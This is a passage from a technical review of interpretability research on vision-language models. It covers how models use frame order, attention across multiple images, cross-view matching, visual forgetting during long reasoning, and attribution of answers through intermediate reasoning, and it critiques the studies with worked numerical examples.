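Exact zeros suggest that a model may be calling every procedure correct, or every one incorrect, which is a simpler explanation than a poor sense of time. Such a model would never change an answer. A model that understood order perfectly might also fall short of the maximum on this measure, because Yang and colleagues made the incorrect procedures by shuffling the steps of real ones. If those clips are in the test, shuffling them again usually leaves them incorrect, so the model should keep its answer.

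Reordering frames can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to the order of events, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the model understood that order. To check for this, Yang and colleagues also reordered videos for questions that don't depend on order. Qwen3-VL-8B changed 28 percent of its correct answers on the order-dependent questions and 9 percent on the others. For InternVL3-8B the figures were 14 and 6 percent, so general disturbance could account for nearly half of its apparent sensitivity to order.

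Yang and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models do comparatively well because of their time-based position codes. But Shi and colleagues found that reversing those codes in Qwen2.5-VL lowered its score by less than 2 points, which makes this explanation doubtful. The codes might help during training even if the finished model barely depends on them, but the models also differ in their training data, which could explain the results too.

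### Plausible attribution from a model that ignores order

Suppose a model answers "opening" whenever it sees a door partly open. In the clip of the door opening, frame 4 shows the partly open door most clearly. The model gives "opening" a probability of 0.90 with all frames and 0.45 without frame 4, so frame 4 scores log(0.90/0.45), or 0.69. In the reversed clip, the same picture is frame 5. Removing it has the same effect, so it gets the same score, even though "opening" is now the wrong answer.

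Both attributions look sensible because they highlight the moment when the door moves. They also pass a deletion test, since removing the highlighted picture lowers the probability. The scores accurately reflect a model that depends on which pictures it receives but not on their order. A person who views the highlighted frames in order can see which way the door moves and may assume that the model used this information too.

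Measuring the interaction between frames doesn't solve the problem. If the model needs to see both a closed and an open door, in either order, the interaction is positive for both clips. The experimenter has to keep all the pictures and change only their arrangement:

$$\text{order effect} = \log p(y \mid \text{frames in order}) - \log p(y \mid \text{frames reversed})$$

The model above gives "opening" a probability of 0.90 for both the original and reversed clips, so its order effect is zero. For a model that gives "opening" 0.90 for the original clip and 0.10 for the reversed one, the order effect is 2.20. Reporting this value next to the frame scores would show whether the answer depends on the order of the frames. With teacher forcing, an experimenter could calculate it at each step of a reasoning trace to find where the model first commits to a direction.

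## Attention to each image while a model reasons about several

Even when a set of photographs has no order, a model has to keep track of which photograph shows what. Most of the experiments on video measured a single next token, but Li (2026), in *Decoding the Pulse of Reasoning VLMs in Multi-Image Understanding Tasks*, followed attention to each image over a whole reasoning trace. Li describes the March 2026 paper as an ongoing project whose results and methods may change.

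### Attention mass per image

Let $\alpha_{k,p}$ be the attention weight from generated token *k* to the visual token at position *p*, and let $S_j$ be the positions that belong to image *j*. The attention mass on that image is the sum

$$a_{k,j} = \sum_{p \in S_j} \alpha_{k,p}$$

The weights are averages over selected attention heads in the first layer, the middle of the network and the last layer. If each of six images has an attention mass of 0.05 when the model writes "car", the images together receive 0.30 of the attention and the text receives the other 0.70. Repeating the calculation for every token in the trace gives one curve per image.

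Li applied this to InternVL3.5-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the 2,600 multiple-choice questions of MuirBench. The tasks include counting objects across images, putting images in order and spotting differences.

While the model wrote about one image, its attention was often spread almost evenly over all the images rather than concentrated on that image. Attention to various images also spiked briefly, in what the paper calls pulses. The paper claims that scattered attention correlates with reasoning errors, but it gives only individual examples and reports no correlation. One could test the claim by measuring, for every sentence that names an image, the share of image attention that falls on that image, then comparing the shares in correct and incorrect answers.

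Averaging over the three depths may account for some of the spread. Suppose the middle layer puts 80 percent of its image attention on image 2, while the first and last layers divide theirs evenly among six images. If all three layers give the images the same total attention, the average share for image 2 is only 38 percent. In several of the video experiments, the last layers made little use of visual tokens, so including the last layer in the average could hide focused attention in layers that matter more. The earlier comparisons on single images also showed that raw attention weights don't reliably indicate what affects a model's output.

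### A bias toward earlier images

Averaged over MuirBench, the first two images received more attention than later ones, whatever the task. Li interprets this as a position bias.

However, the average combines sets of two to six images, which can produce the same pattern without any bias. Suppose half the sets have two images and half have six, and the model always gives the images 0.30 of its attention, divided equally. Each image then gets 0.15 in the small sets and 0.05 in the large ones. Positions 1 and 2 occur in both kinds of set and average 0.10, while positions 3 to 6 occur only in the large sets and average 0.05. The first two images therefore appear to get twice as much attention as the others.

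An image's content may also affect how much attention it receives. When a question asks which photograph matches a reference photograph, the reference usually comes first, and the model may attend to it repeatedly because the other photographs must be compared with it. An experimenter could separate the effects of position and content by using only sets of the same size and rotating the images so that each one appears in every position.

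### Miscounted cars and a mistaken building

The first of the paper's two examples is a question about how many cars appear in six images. There are two, both in image 5. The model wrote that image 5 showed one car, then reported one car each in images 2 and 6, and answered three. While it described image 5, the image it attended to most kept changing from token to token. With PulseFocus, the paper's intervention, attention stayed on image 5 while the model described it. The model then found a white car and a dark one there and none elsewhere, and answered two.

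In the second example, the model had to find which of four photographs showed the same building as a reference photograph, but none of them did. The model wrote about image 2 three times while most of its image attention was on image 1, and concluded that image 2 matched. Li describes this mismatch between text and attention as confusion of image identity.

That may be what happened, but attention to image 1 isn't a mistake in itself. Image 1 is the reference photograph, and the model has to compare it with image 2 to decide whether they show the same building. The model would be making a mistake if it described details from image 1 as part of image 2. An experimenter could check for this by replacing image 1 with a picture of a different building and keeping the original text fixed through teacher forcing. If the description of image 2 became much less probable, some of it probably came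 from image 1.

### Lowering attention to the other images

PulseFocus requires no training. It makes the model alternate between planning blocks, in which it chooses the next image to examine, and focus blocks, in which it describes that image. While the model writes a focus block, the method lowers the attention scores toward all other images, in every layer and head:

$$\tilde{s}_{k,p} = \begin{cases} s_{k,p} & \text{if } p \text{ is in the chosen image or in the text} \\ s_{k,p} - \lambda & \text{if } p \text{ is in another image} \end{cases}$$

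Here *s* is the score before the softmax and λ is 2. Subtracting 2 from a score multiplies its weight by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135, before rescaling. The gate therefore reduces attention to the other images without blocking it completely. In the earlier example of six images with 0.05 each, choosing image 5 would have this effect:

| Target of attention | Without the gate | With the gate on image 5 |
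|---|---|---|
| Image 5 | 0.050 | 0.064 |
| Each of the other five images | 0.050 | 0.009 |
| Text | 0.700 | 0.893 |

Image 5's share of image attention rises from 17 to 60 percent, but the amount of attention it receives rises only from 0.050 to 0.064, because most of the attention taken from the other images goes to the text. In this example, the gate mainly suppresses the other images. It also can't undo any mixing from when the model first processed the images.

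The more concentrated attention in the two PulseFocus examples shows that the gate works as designed. It is weaker evidence that scattered attention caused the original errors, because the required format also changed what the model wrote.

A third part of the method limits the length of the trace. A planning block can have at most 256 tokens, a focus block at most 192, and the trace at most 12 rounds of planning and focusing.

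### Which part of the method produced the gains

The paper reports these accuracies, with a label for the version of the method behind each result:

| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary reasoning | PulseFocus | Gain (points) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuirBench | InternVL3.5-8B | 56.81% | 57.88% | 1.07 | Gating |
| MuirBench | Qwen3-VL-4B | 55.56% | 56.38% | 0.82 | Budget |
| BLINK | InternVL3.5-8B | 50.45% | 54.18% | 3.73 | Budget |
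| BLINK | Qwen3-VL-2B | 55.55% | 56.40% | 0.85 | Budget |

The largest gain, on BLINK, therefore comes from a version named for its length limits. The paper elsewhere calls it PulseFocus "with budget control", so it may also use the gate. Li lists the plan-and-focus format without the gate as a comparison but gives no results for it. Without those results, it is unclear how much of either gain comes from changing attention and how much from writing in a more orderly way.

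The gain on MuirBench is also small, at 28 more correct answers out of 2,600. If 400 answers had switched between right and wrong at random, a net change of about 20 in either direction would be typical. The paper doesn't report how many answers switched.

BLINK has 14 tasks and allows a closer check, because the paper gives the accuracy on each. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *BLINK*, built it from problems that people can solve at a glance, and five of the tasks (counting, relative depth, object localization, relative reflectance and spatial relation) use only one image per question. With one image, there are no others for the gate to suppress. Converting the percentages back into numbers of correct answers gives:

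| BLINK tasks | Questions | Correct, ordinary reasoning | Correct, PulseFocus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-view reasoning | 133 | 46 | 67 | +21 |
| Five tasks with one image | 643 | 395 | 408 | +13 |
| The other eight tasks | 1,125 | 518 | 555 | +37 |
| Total | 1,901 | 959 | 1,030 | +71 |

The gate can't have produced the 13 extra correct answers on single-image questions. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points on relative reflectance, where the model must pick the darker of two points on a surface, and by 4.9 points on spatial relation. These gains must come from the format, the length limits or chance, which could also contribute to the gains on the other tasks.

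Accuracy on multi-view reasoning rose more than on any other task, from 34.59 to 50.38 percent. Each question shows two photographs of an object and asks whether the camera moved left or right between them. Guessing between the two options would give 50 percent, so the model went from well below chance to about chance. This task accounts for 21 of the 71 extra correct answers on BLINK, but the gain isn't evidence that the model learned to combine the two views.

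Always choosing the more common direction may score higher than PulseFocus's 50 percent on this task. On the same questions, Fu and colleagues report 55.64 percent for GPT-4V and 44.36 percent for Gemini Pro, two older commercial models. These scores add up to exactly 100, as they would if one model always answered "left" and the other always answered "right". The same pattern appears on a separate test set, where six models scored 41.35 percent and two scored 58.65 percent.

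The original score of 34.59 percent is too low to be due to chance. The model may often have failed to produce a usable answer, which probably also explains why Qwen-VL-Max scored 3.33 percent on BLINK's jigsaw task, which has two options. Or the model may have detected the change between the photographs but inferred the opposite camera movement, since objects shift to the right in the picture when the camera moves to the left. In that case, it was already using both photographs.

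### What goes wrong as images are added

In *More Images, More Problems?*, Das, Bulat and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of evidence and the number of irrelevant images separately. Their benchmark, MIMIC, has 13,800 open-ended questions about sets of ordinary photographs. The model must count objects, list them, find one that appears in every image, or find one that appears in only a minority.

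Irrelevant images reduced accuracy much more when the evidence was spread over several images. As the number of irrelevant images rose from 1 to 34, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy at counting objects fell from 79.0 to 66.5 percent when all the objects were in one image, and from 75.0 to 12.5 percent when they were spread over two. A model that counted each of the two images independently with 66.5 percent accuracy would get both right about 44 percent of the time. Two images may also contain more objects, which makes counting harder, but in a second test that kept the number of objects fixed, the model still scored only 9 percent when four objects were spread over four images.

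The researchers also tested whether the number of images or the number of visual tokens caused the problem. Averaging neighbouring visual tokens, which shortened the input by a factor of four to eight, improved counting in all the models. Blurring the images while keeping the same number of tokens did not produce the same gains. They conclude that input length is the main cause.

A further experiment by Das and colleagues suggests that something besides input length affects the scores. They joined the images into one large picture, keeping the number of visual tokens about the same. Qwen2-VL-7B's score rose from 35.3 to 51.1 percent on finding the uncommon object and fell from 61.3 to 51.7 percent on finding the common one. Joining the images removes the markers between them and lets the encoder process parts of several images together, and either change could affect the result.

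Their main evidence on attention is about how visual tokens attend to each other before the model writes anything. In 50 examples with four images each, LLaVA-OneVision's visual tokens attended heavily to other images in early layers and mostly to their own image in deeper layers. Sets of six images showed the same change around the middle of the network.

High attention between images in early layers can occur without the model integrating evidence. With four images of equal size and a causal mask, attention spread evenly over all permitted positions would put about 59 percent of the weight on other images. The later shift toward a token's own image is therefore more informative than the early attention to other images.

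Das and colleagues then trained models in which visual tokens could attend only to their own image in certain layers. In the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters and 24 layers, the restriction worked best in the second half of the layers. Restricting the first half instead lowered accuracy on finding the uncommon object from 50.9 to 28.8 percent. This agrees with the video results in *Map the Flow*. With 1.5 billion parameters, however, the restricted model averaged 46.4 percent on the four tasks, compared with 54.7 percent for the unrestricted model. The two models were trained with different methods, so the restriction may not have caused the difference.

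Only one example in the study shows attention from an answer to the images. At layer 15, the original model didn't attend to a potted plant in the third image and gave the wrong count, while a retrained model attended to the plant and counted correctly. This resembles the car example, but it covers only one layer and doesn't follow a reasoning trace. Li cites the study in connection with position bias, but its experiments vary the number of images and the spread of evidence, not the position of the relevant image.

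### Matching objects across several views of one scene

A model can describe photographs of different places one at a time, but when they show the same place from different positions, it also has to work out which objects are the same. For example, suppose two cameras face each other from the north and south walls of a room. Each photograph shows three chairs, and two of the chairs appear in both, so the room has 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 chairs. To find that two chairs are shared, the model has to match chairs across the photographs, even though a chair may look quite different from behind.

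Hiding one chair at a time would show whether a model has done this matching:

| How the model counts | Answer with everything visible | Shared chair hidden in photograph A | Chair seen only in A hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches chairs across views | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Adds the two counts | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Reports the larger count | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Hiding a shared chair in one photograph doesn't change the answer of the model that matches correctly, because the other photograph still shows the chair. The shared chair is redundant evidence, so it scores zero. For the model that adds the counts, hiding any chair in photograph A has the same effect. A zero score for the shared chair is therefore a sign of correct reasoning in this case.

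A model may have to combine images to work out the layout of a room. Suppose two photographs are taken by cameras facing each other. Photograph A shows a lamp to the left of a sofa, and photograph B shows a bookcase to the left of the same sofa. From A's position, the bookcase is to the right of the sofa, so the order from left to right is lamp, sofa, bookcase. Neither photograph shows all three objects, so the model has to recognise the sofa in both, infer that the cameras face each other and reverse one of the directions. If it skips the reversal, it will place both the lamp and the bookcase to the left of the sofa and won't be able to tell which is further left.

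Several benchmarks test these abilities. According to *SATURN* (2026), one of the three tasks in *MindCube* (2025) requires a model to work out a layout from four views at right angles to each other, with many objects partly hidden.

Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing from Another Perspective*, tested models on 2,132 questions about 90 real scenes filmed from at least three positions. On a sample of 250 questions, people averaged 82.0 percent and the best of five models 59.6 percent. In the counting task, the researchers compared scenes where one view shows everyone with scenes where the people are split between views:

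| Model and prompt | Everyone visible in one view | People split between views |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to match people in writing | 69.1% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4o, with matching marks on the images | 80.0% | 67.3% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 73.2% | 65.5% |
| InternVL2.5-38B, told to match people in writing | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| InternVL2.5-38B, with matching marks on the images | 78.2% | 74.5% |

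In one example, GPT-4o counted three people in one view and two in the other, and answered three. This is the third strategy in the chair table, which works whenever one view shows everyone. When people were split between views, GPT-4o scored 20 points higher if it was told to describe each person, match the descriptions across views and count each person once. The same instruction hardly helped InternVL2.5-38B. Marks that identify the same object in each image helped both models in both kinds of scene, which suggests that matching is much of the difficulty. Most of the percentages are based on about 55 questions per condition, so differences of 2 to 4 points are only one or two questions.

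Yeh and colleagues also asked most questions, apart from those on counting, in a second form, for example with the two views exchanged. On questions about relative distance, GPT-4o got one form right and the other wrong in about 70 percent of pairs. A model that was equally accurate on both forms and answered them independently would get exactly one right in at most half of pairs. The higher rate suggests that GPT-4o often kept the same preference when the correct answer changed, perhaps for a particular view or option. This could be related to the position bias in attention, but the study didn't measure attention.

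Newer models benefit more from additional views. *MultiView-Bench* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tests models on synthetic scenes with three labelled axes. For each axis, the model has to state whether one object lies in the positive direction from another, in the negative direction, or level with it. There are 27 possible answers, so guessing gives 3.7 percent accuracy. With a single view, all 15 models scored below 34 percent. Six views raised the accuracy of the eight newer models by an average of 25.5 percentage points. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 63.3 percent on scenes where objects could be placed freely.

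These gains show that the models use the additional images, but not necessarily that they combine them. One of the six views may make the answer easier to see than the single view did. Testing the models on each of the six views alone and comparing the best result with the result for the full set would help settle this.

Zhang and colleagues also divided the task into four steps: identifying the objects, describing their positions within one picture, working out which way the axes point, and converting those positions into positions in the room. Models usually managed the first two steps and failed at the third. This shows where in the written reasoning the error occurs, but not which view led to it.

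None of the multi-view studies described here traces individual reasoning steps to individual views. The total attention on each image could be a first measure, but it would be hard to interpret when a model decides whether a chair in photograph B is the same as one in photograph A. That step needs both photographs, and a gate that suppressed one could remove part of the evidence for the match.

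## Removing images partway through the reasoning

Removing the images partway through a model's reasoning trace shows how long the model continues to need them, whereas removing them before it writes anything shows whether it needs them at all. In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed the image partway through the reasoning, using questions with one image each.

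### Cutting the trace into eighths

The researchers used QVQ-72B-Preview, an open model with 72 billion parameters that writes long reasoning traces. They took questions from MathVista, a benchmark of math problems with pictures, dropped the 30.9 percent that the model could answer from the text alone, and called the rest MathVista-Hard.

They let the model answer each remaining question normally and divided its output into eight parts of equal length. For each cutoff *k* from 0 to 7, they gave the model the question and the first *k*/8 of that output, without the image, and let it write the rest again. They removed the image by resetting the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The model then processed the kept text without the image, so only the words carried over.

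The model answered 43.1 percent of the questions correctly with normal reasoning and 40.9 percent when it lost the image at the midpoint. Early removal cost about 20 points. If *R*(*k*) is the accuracy after removal at cutoff *k*, the loss is

$$\Delta_{\text{visual}}(k) = R_{\text{full}} - R(k), \qquad \Delta_{\text{visual}}(k) \propto e^{-k}$$

The second part describes the general shape better than the exact rate. At *k* = 0 the model has only the question, and the researchers had already excluded questions it could answer without images, so the loss should be close to the full 43 points. Multiplying by $e^{-4}$ would leave 0.8 points at the midpoint, but the measured loss is 2.2. A loss that roughly halves with each eighth fits better and gives about 20 points at *k* = 1.

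The small loss at the midpoint could mean that the first half of the trace contains every fact the model needs, or that it already contains the answer and the model spends the second half checking it. Asking the model for an immediate answer at each cutoff, with and without the image, would help distinguish these cases.

*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) uses a milder form of removal on eight models, deleting the keys and values of the visual tokens at a chosen point but keeping those of the text. The model computed the text's keys and values while it could still attend to the image, so they may contain visual information that isn't in the words themselves.

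### The decline in attention to the image

Sun and colleagues also measured the share of attention each layer gave to the image. It was high one-eighth of the way through the trace and then gradually fell. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) show it falling to almost nothing in Vision-R1, another reasoning model, on one example from the mathematics benchmark MathVerse. Both groups call the decline "visual forgetting".

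Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, averaged Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention over four benchmarks. Attention to the image rose at first and then declined. The ratio of late to early visual attention averaged 0.680 in correct responses and 0.532 in incorrect ones.

Part of such a decline occurs because the amount of text grows. Suppose a model divides its attention equally among 1,000 visual tokens, 100 question tokens and everything it has written. After it writes 100 tokens, the image gets 1,000/1,200 of the attention, or 83 percent. After 4,000 tokens, the image gets 1,000/5,100, or 20 percent, although the model still weights every token equally. If incorrect responses tend to be longer, this effect would also lower their ratio. Comparing correct and incorrect traces of the same length would remove the effect.

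The decline also occurs with several images. *IMAgent* (Dong, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared how Qwen2.5-VL-7B divides its attention with one image and with several. With several, the model attended to the images mainly at the start, and their share of its attention approached zero late in the trace. Longer text can't easily explain such a large drop. Some of the image sets in the study's data average more than 12,000 tokens at full resolution, so if the model attended equally to every token, most of its attention would still be on the images even after a long trace.

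Their analysis adds up the attention on all the images, so it doesn't show whether the model stopped attending to every image at the same time. It also doesn't show that the decline hurts the answers. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored lower on all four of their multi-image benchmarks when it reasoned step by step, averaging 52.3 percent compared with 54.6 percent when it answered directly. Dong and colleagues suspect the loss of attention is the reason.

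### Showing the image again

If a model does worse because it has stopped using the image, showing the image again should help. Tian and colleagues reinserted the image at four roughly evenly spaced points in the reasoning. Accuracy averaged about 1.5 points higher than with ordinary reasoning across their models and benchmarks. In a second version, they inserted only a sentence such as "I need to see the image". Both versions sharply raised attention to the image, but showing it again improved accuracy more.

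Tian and colleagues conclude that visual forgetting is the fundamental cause holding back multimodal reasoning. That seems too strong given a gain of 1.5 points. They classify 55 percent of Vision-R1's errors as perception errors. For a model with 60 percent accuracy, these would account for 22 of the 40 points lost, and showing the image again would leave most of them uncorrected.

Stopping Vision-R1 early also gives evidence that models go wrong as they continue reasoning. When asked for its answer at earlier points, the model was right at least once on about a third of the questions it eventually got wrong because of perception errors. Lucky guesses inflate this count, since one correct early answer is enough for a question to be included. Five independent random guesses among four options would include the right one 76 percent of the time. A stronger test would choose one stopping point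 in advance and also count the questions the model would get wrong by stopping there but right by continuing.

Take-along Visual Conditioning, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, shows the image again during training, during use, or both. It inserts a compressed copy of the image with the words "Let me see the image again". These are the average scores of Qwen2-VL-7B on three mathematics benchmarks after training on long reasoning traces:

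| Image shown again | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 38.3% |
| During use only | 41.0% |
| During training only | 41.4% |
| During training and use | 43.2% |

Showing the image again during use therefore added 2.7 points without the special training and 1.8 points with it.

The gain was smaller with short traces of at most 512 tokens. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) tested eight open models on questions about depth and position. Reasoning before answering significantly lowered the accuracy of six of them, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. Showing the image again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points, so the image being too far back in the context was evidently not the cause of the errors.

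IMAgent controls when it views an image again, and it can either zoom in on part of a numbered image or request the whole image. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 60.0 percent on the four multi-image benchmarks, 5.4 points above direct answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On the study's own multi-image test, 30 percent of its requests were for a whole image, compared with at most 7 percent on the three single-image benchmarks.

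The model's frequent requests for another view fit the idea that several images are harder to keep track of than one. But they don't prove that it needed another view, because the training rewarded correct answers more when the model had used a tool. Zooming also supplies detail that the first view may have lacked. To separate these effects, an experimenter could replace the returned image with a blank one and measure how much accuracy falls.

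### Training models to keep using the image

Several methods from 2026 try to prevent the decline without inserting the image again. Wang and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for each response. They give extra weight to words whose internal vectors resemble those of the image, especially late in the reasoning. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.3 percent on four vision-dependent benchmarks, compared with 59.6 percent for a model trained similarly without this weighting.

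Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember-R1*, reward attention to the image directly, along with the mention of visible details and attention to relevant regions. The reward for sustained attention is

$$r = 1 + \mu_{\text{end}} - \mu_{\text{start}}$$

where μ is the average share of attention on the image in the first or last part of the response. A response that goes from 0.30 to 0.10 gets 0.80, while one that stays at 0.10 throughout gets 1.00. On its own, this term would favour the response that attends less to the image. It also uses attention in the final layer, where several of the video experiments found that models made little use of visual tokens.

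Remember-R1-7B scored 69.8 percent on MathVista. Chen and colleagues reported 62.1 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model with Take-along Visual Conditioning, but Sun and colleagues reported 68.1 percent for it. Using Sun and colleagues' score reduces Remember-R1-7B's lead from 7.7 points to 1.7.

*Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures dependence on the image by removing it instead of by using attention. The method uses teacher forcing to compare the model's next-word probabilities with and without the image. Where the model is uncertain what to write next, training rewards a larger difference over the following words. This difference is closer than attention to what a removal experiment measures, but a large difference shows only that the image affects the text, not that it makes the text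 more accurate. Gong and colleagues report higher accuracy than comparable training methods on several models.

### Has the model forgotten the image or written it down?

The decline has two readings. On the first, the model forgets the image and drifts, relying more and more on its own text even when the image would correct it. On the second, it has put what it needs into words and no longer needs to look. These are their predictions:

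| Test | If the model forgets | If it has written down what it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early removal | Large loss | Large loss | About 20 points |
| Late removal | Small loss, because it was already ignoring the image | Small loss, because the text is enough | 2.2 points at the midpoint |
| Image shown again | Clear gain | Little or no gain | About 1.5 points on long traces, at most 0.8 on short ones |

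Sun and colleagues take the small loss from late removal as a sign of forgetting, but both readings predict it. The results from showing the image again favour the second reading, although the 1.5-point difference suggests that some traces leave out or misstate something in the image.

In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested the second reading more directly by varying what the text contained. Their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, first had to identify which quarter of a synthetic picture contained a certain object, such as the only yellow star. It then had to count the objects of another colour in that quarter, reasoning step by step. Its first answer was correct but included none of the colours it needed for the count.

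The researchers used attention knockout to block access to the image while the model wrote its second answer. Accuracy fell when they did this before the model had written any of the colours. When they waited until it had written all the relevant ones, they found no overall loss of accuracy.

Blocking attention might also disturb the model in ways unrelated to the picture's content. As a check, they replaced the image's keys and values with those from a copy whose objects had different colours. This moved the model's answers toward the count in the altered picture only if the swap came before the model had stated the colours.

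The later test's position in the trace could explain part of the difference. But when Osaka and colleagues supplied a list of the objects and their colours as text, blocking the image hardly mattered, even at the start of the answer. With a similar list that left out the colours, blocking the image still hurt the model's performance. The content of the text therefore matters, not just its length.

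*Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* (2026) extends this to conversations, using images that show two facts, only one of which the model has stated in an earlier reply. Stating a fact made it recoverable without the image and reduced how much the image later contributed to it, in 79 of 80 images. Unstated facts were not reliably recoverable without the image, even though the model had processed it.

The written words aren't the only place where visual information survives. Osaka and colleagues gave the model the same 64 tokens of earlier reasoning and varied whether the question could attend to the image. Then they blocked the image from token 65 onward:

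| Source of the 64 tokens | Could the question attend to the image? | Accuracy with the image available | Accuracy with it blocked | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run in which it could | Yes | 87% | 81% | 6 |
| A run in which it could | No | 80% | 66% | 14 |
| A run in which it could not | Yes | 83% | 67% | 16 |
| A run in which it could not | No | 69% | 33% | 36 |

With identical text, the loss was 8 or 20 points smaller when the question could attend to the image, so the stored vectors must carry some visual information as well as the words. Sun and colleagues' cache reset deleted those vectors too, so their midpoint result shows that the kept text was nearly enough by itself, whether it contained the relevant facts or the answer.

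The evidence favours the second reading for most of the lost attention, but it doesn't rule out forgetting on particular questions. As in the knockout experiments on video, a zero loss doesn't show that the image was unused.

### The red car in frame 3

The result of a removal test depends on what happens to the text. Suppose a model receives eight frames from a street camera and has to say which frame shows a red car. It writes "the red car appears in frame 3" and answers "3". An experimenter then removes all the frames in one of two ways. The probabilities are made up for illustration:

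| Frames | Text | Probability of answering "3" |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Original sentence | 0.97 |
| Removed after the sentence | Original sentence kept | 0.96 |
| Removed from the start | New reasoning written without frames | 0.125 |

The log-probability falls by only 0.01 when the sentence is kept, because the model can copy the number from it. Without the sentence, the model has to guess among eight frames, and the log-probability falls by 2.05.

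Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Keeping the text tests whether the model still needs the frames after writing it, while rewriting the text tests whether the model could have reached the answer without them. The first result alone misses what the frames contributed indirectly through the text, which methods that trace evidence through the text try to recover.

The test by Sun and colleagues combines the two. It keeps the trace up to the cutoff and lets the model rewrite the rest. An early cutoff therefore mainly measures whether the model could manage without the image, while a late cutoff mainly measures whether the model still needs it.

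Keeping the text also preserves its mistakes. If the model had written "frame 5", it might answer "5" even with all the frames still available. Zhang tested something similar by keeping a model's own reasoning, without its concluding sentence, and swapping the image for one with the opposite answer. On a scale where 100 means the answer follows the image completely, the swap had an effect of up to 77 points when seven open models answered directly, although three of them scored below 14. With the reasoning kept, the effect was only 2 to 9 points. On mirrored photographs, the average effect fell from 69.6 to 3.4 points.

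These models followed the text even though they had the image, which helps explain why showing the image again recovered so little. Neither reading is quite right in this case, because the model has written down the information it seems to need, but what it wrote may be false.

Among the newest commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon instead followed the new image when it contradicted their own text. Three other commercial models followed the text, but Zhang had switched off their reasoning, so the difference may depend on whether a model can reason again before answering.

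When a question depends on several frames, a sentence may record evidence from one frame but omit evidence the model needs from another. Suppose the question is whether the red car, in frame 3 of eight, appears before a bus, which is in frame 6. If the frames are removed when the model has written only the sentence about the car, its text doesn't give the bus's position. If the model then treats the bus as equally likely to be in any of the other seven frames, it will put the chance that the car came first at 5/7, or 71 percent, because five of those frames come after frame 3.

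This suggests a test that could distinguish between the two interpretations in video. Immediately after the model writes the sentence about the car, an experimenter would remove either frame 3 or frame 6, keep the existing text and let the model continue. If the model has already written down the necessary information from frame 3, removing that frame should have little effect, but removing frame 6 should have a large one. If the model has stopped using the frames altogether, removing either one should have little effect.

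## Tracing visual evidence through intermediate reasoning

In the red car example, most attribution methods would credit the answer "3" to the sentence that names frame 3 and give the frame itself little credit. Several methods from 2026 try to recover the frame's indirect contribution by also tracing the generated text back to the input.

### Credit that stops at the model's own text

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured the problem on Qwen3-8B, a text-only model. The model had to find several items scattered through a long document, either answering at once or reasoning first. When it reasoned first, the share of credit that AttnLRP assigned to the model's own text rose from about 80 percent to over 90. The share of relevant input tokens that ranked in the top tenth of the input by credit fell from 26 percent to below 10, although the model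 answered correctly both ways.

The FlashTrace method works in hops. It first scores how much each earlier token contributed to the answer. The next hop targets the reasoning tokens, weighted by their scores, and scores what contributed to them. An input token's final score combines its scores from all hops.

Within a hop, FlashTrace scores a contribution *z* to a vector *y* by how much smaller *y* would be without it:

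$$\text{score} = \max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\bigr)$$

The double bars stand for the sum of the entries' absolute values. If *y* is (3, 1) and *z* is (2, 0), the score is 4 − 2 = 2. If *z* is (−2, 0), the score is zero, so the score doesn't distinguish a contribution that opposes the result from one that has no effect.

Scoring every target token separately would take hours for a long trace. FlashTrace adds up the target tokens' vectors and scores the sum once per hop, which makes it more than 130 times faster than the methods Pan and colleagues compared it with. But it follows only a chosen number of hops, so it misses evidence that passes through more steps.

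### The three stages of VTRACE

VTRACE, which Yuan and colleagues released in September 2026, adds up paths of every length. It starts with a matrix *W* of direct contributions, in which $W_{ij}$ scores what token *i* contributes to a later token *j*:

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\Bigl[\sum_{h} \alpha_{ji}^{(\ell,h)}\ \tilde f_i^{(\ell,h)} \cdot \Delta_j^{(\ell)}\Bigr]_+}{\lVert \Delta_j^{(\ell)} \rVert_2}$$

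Here $\Delta_j$ is the total that attention adds to token *j* in layer *ℓ*, α is the weight head *h* gives to token *i*, and $\tilde f_i$ is the vector token *i* supplies through that head. The dot product measures how far that vector points in the direction of $\Delta_j$. The method keeps only positive results and averages them over the *L* layers.

The tilde marks a correction for token type. VTRACE subtracts the average over all image tokens from each image token's vector, and it does the same for the words of the prompt. Without this step, VTRACE could credit a patch for something that every patch supplies equally.

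The second stage adds up the paths. Dividing *W* by its largest entry gives $\widehat W$, whose square contains the two-step paths: each entry multiplies the two contributions along a path and sums over every possible token in between. The cube contains the three-step paths, and so on. A path weight γ sets how much longer paths count:

$$R = \gamma \widehat W + \gamma^2 \widehat W^2 + \gamma^3 \widehat W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma \widehat W)^{-1} - I$$

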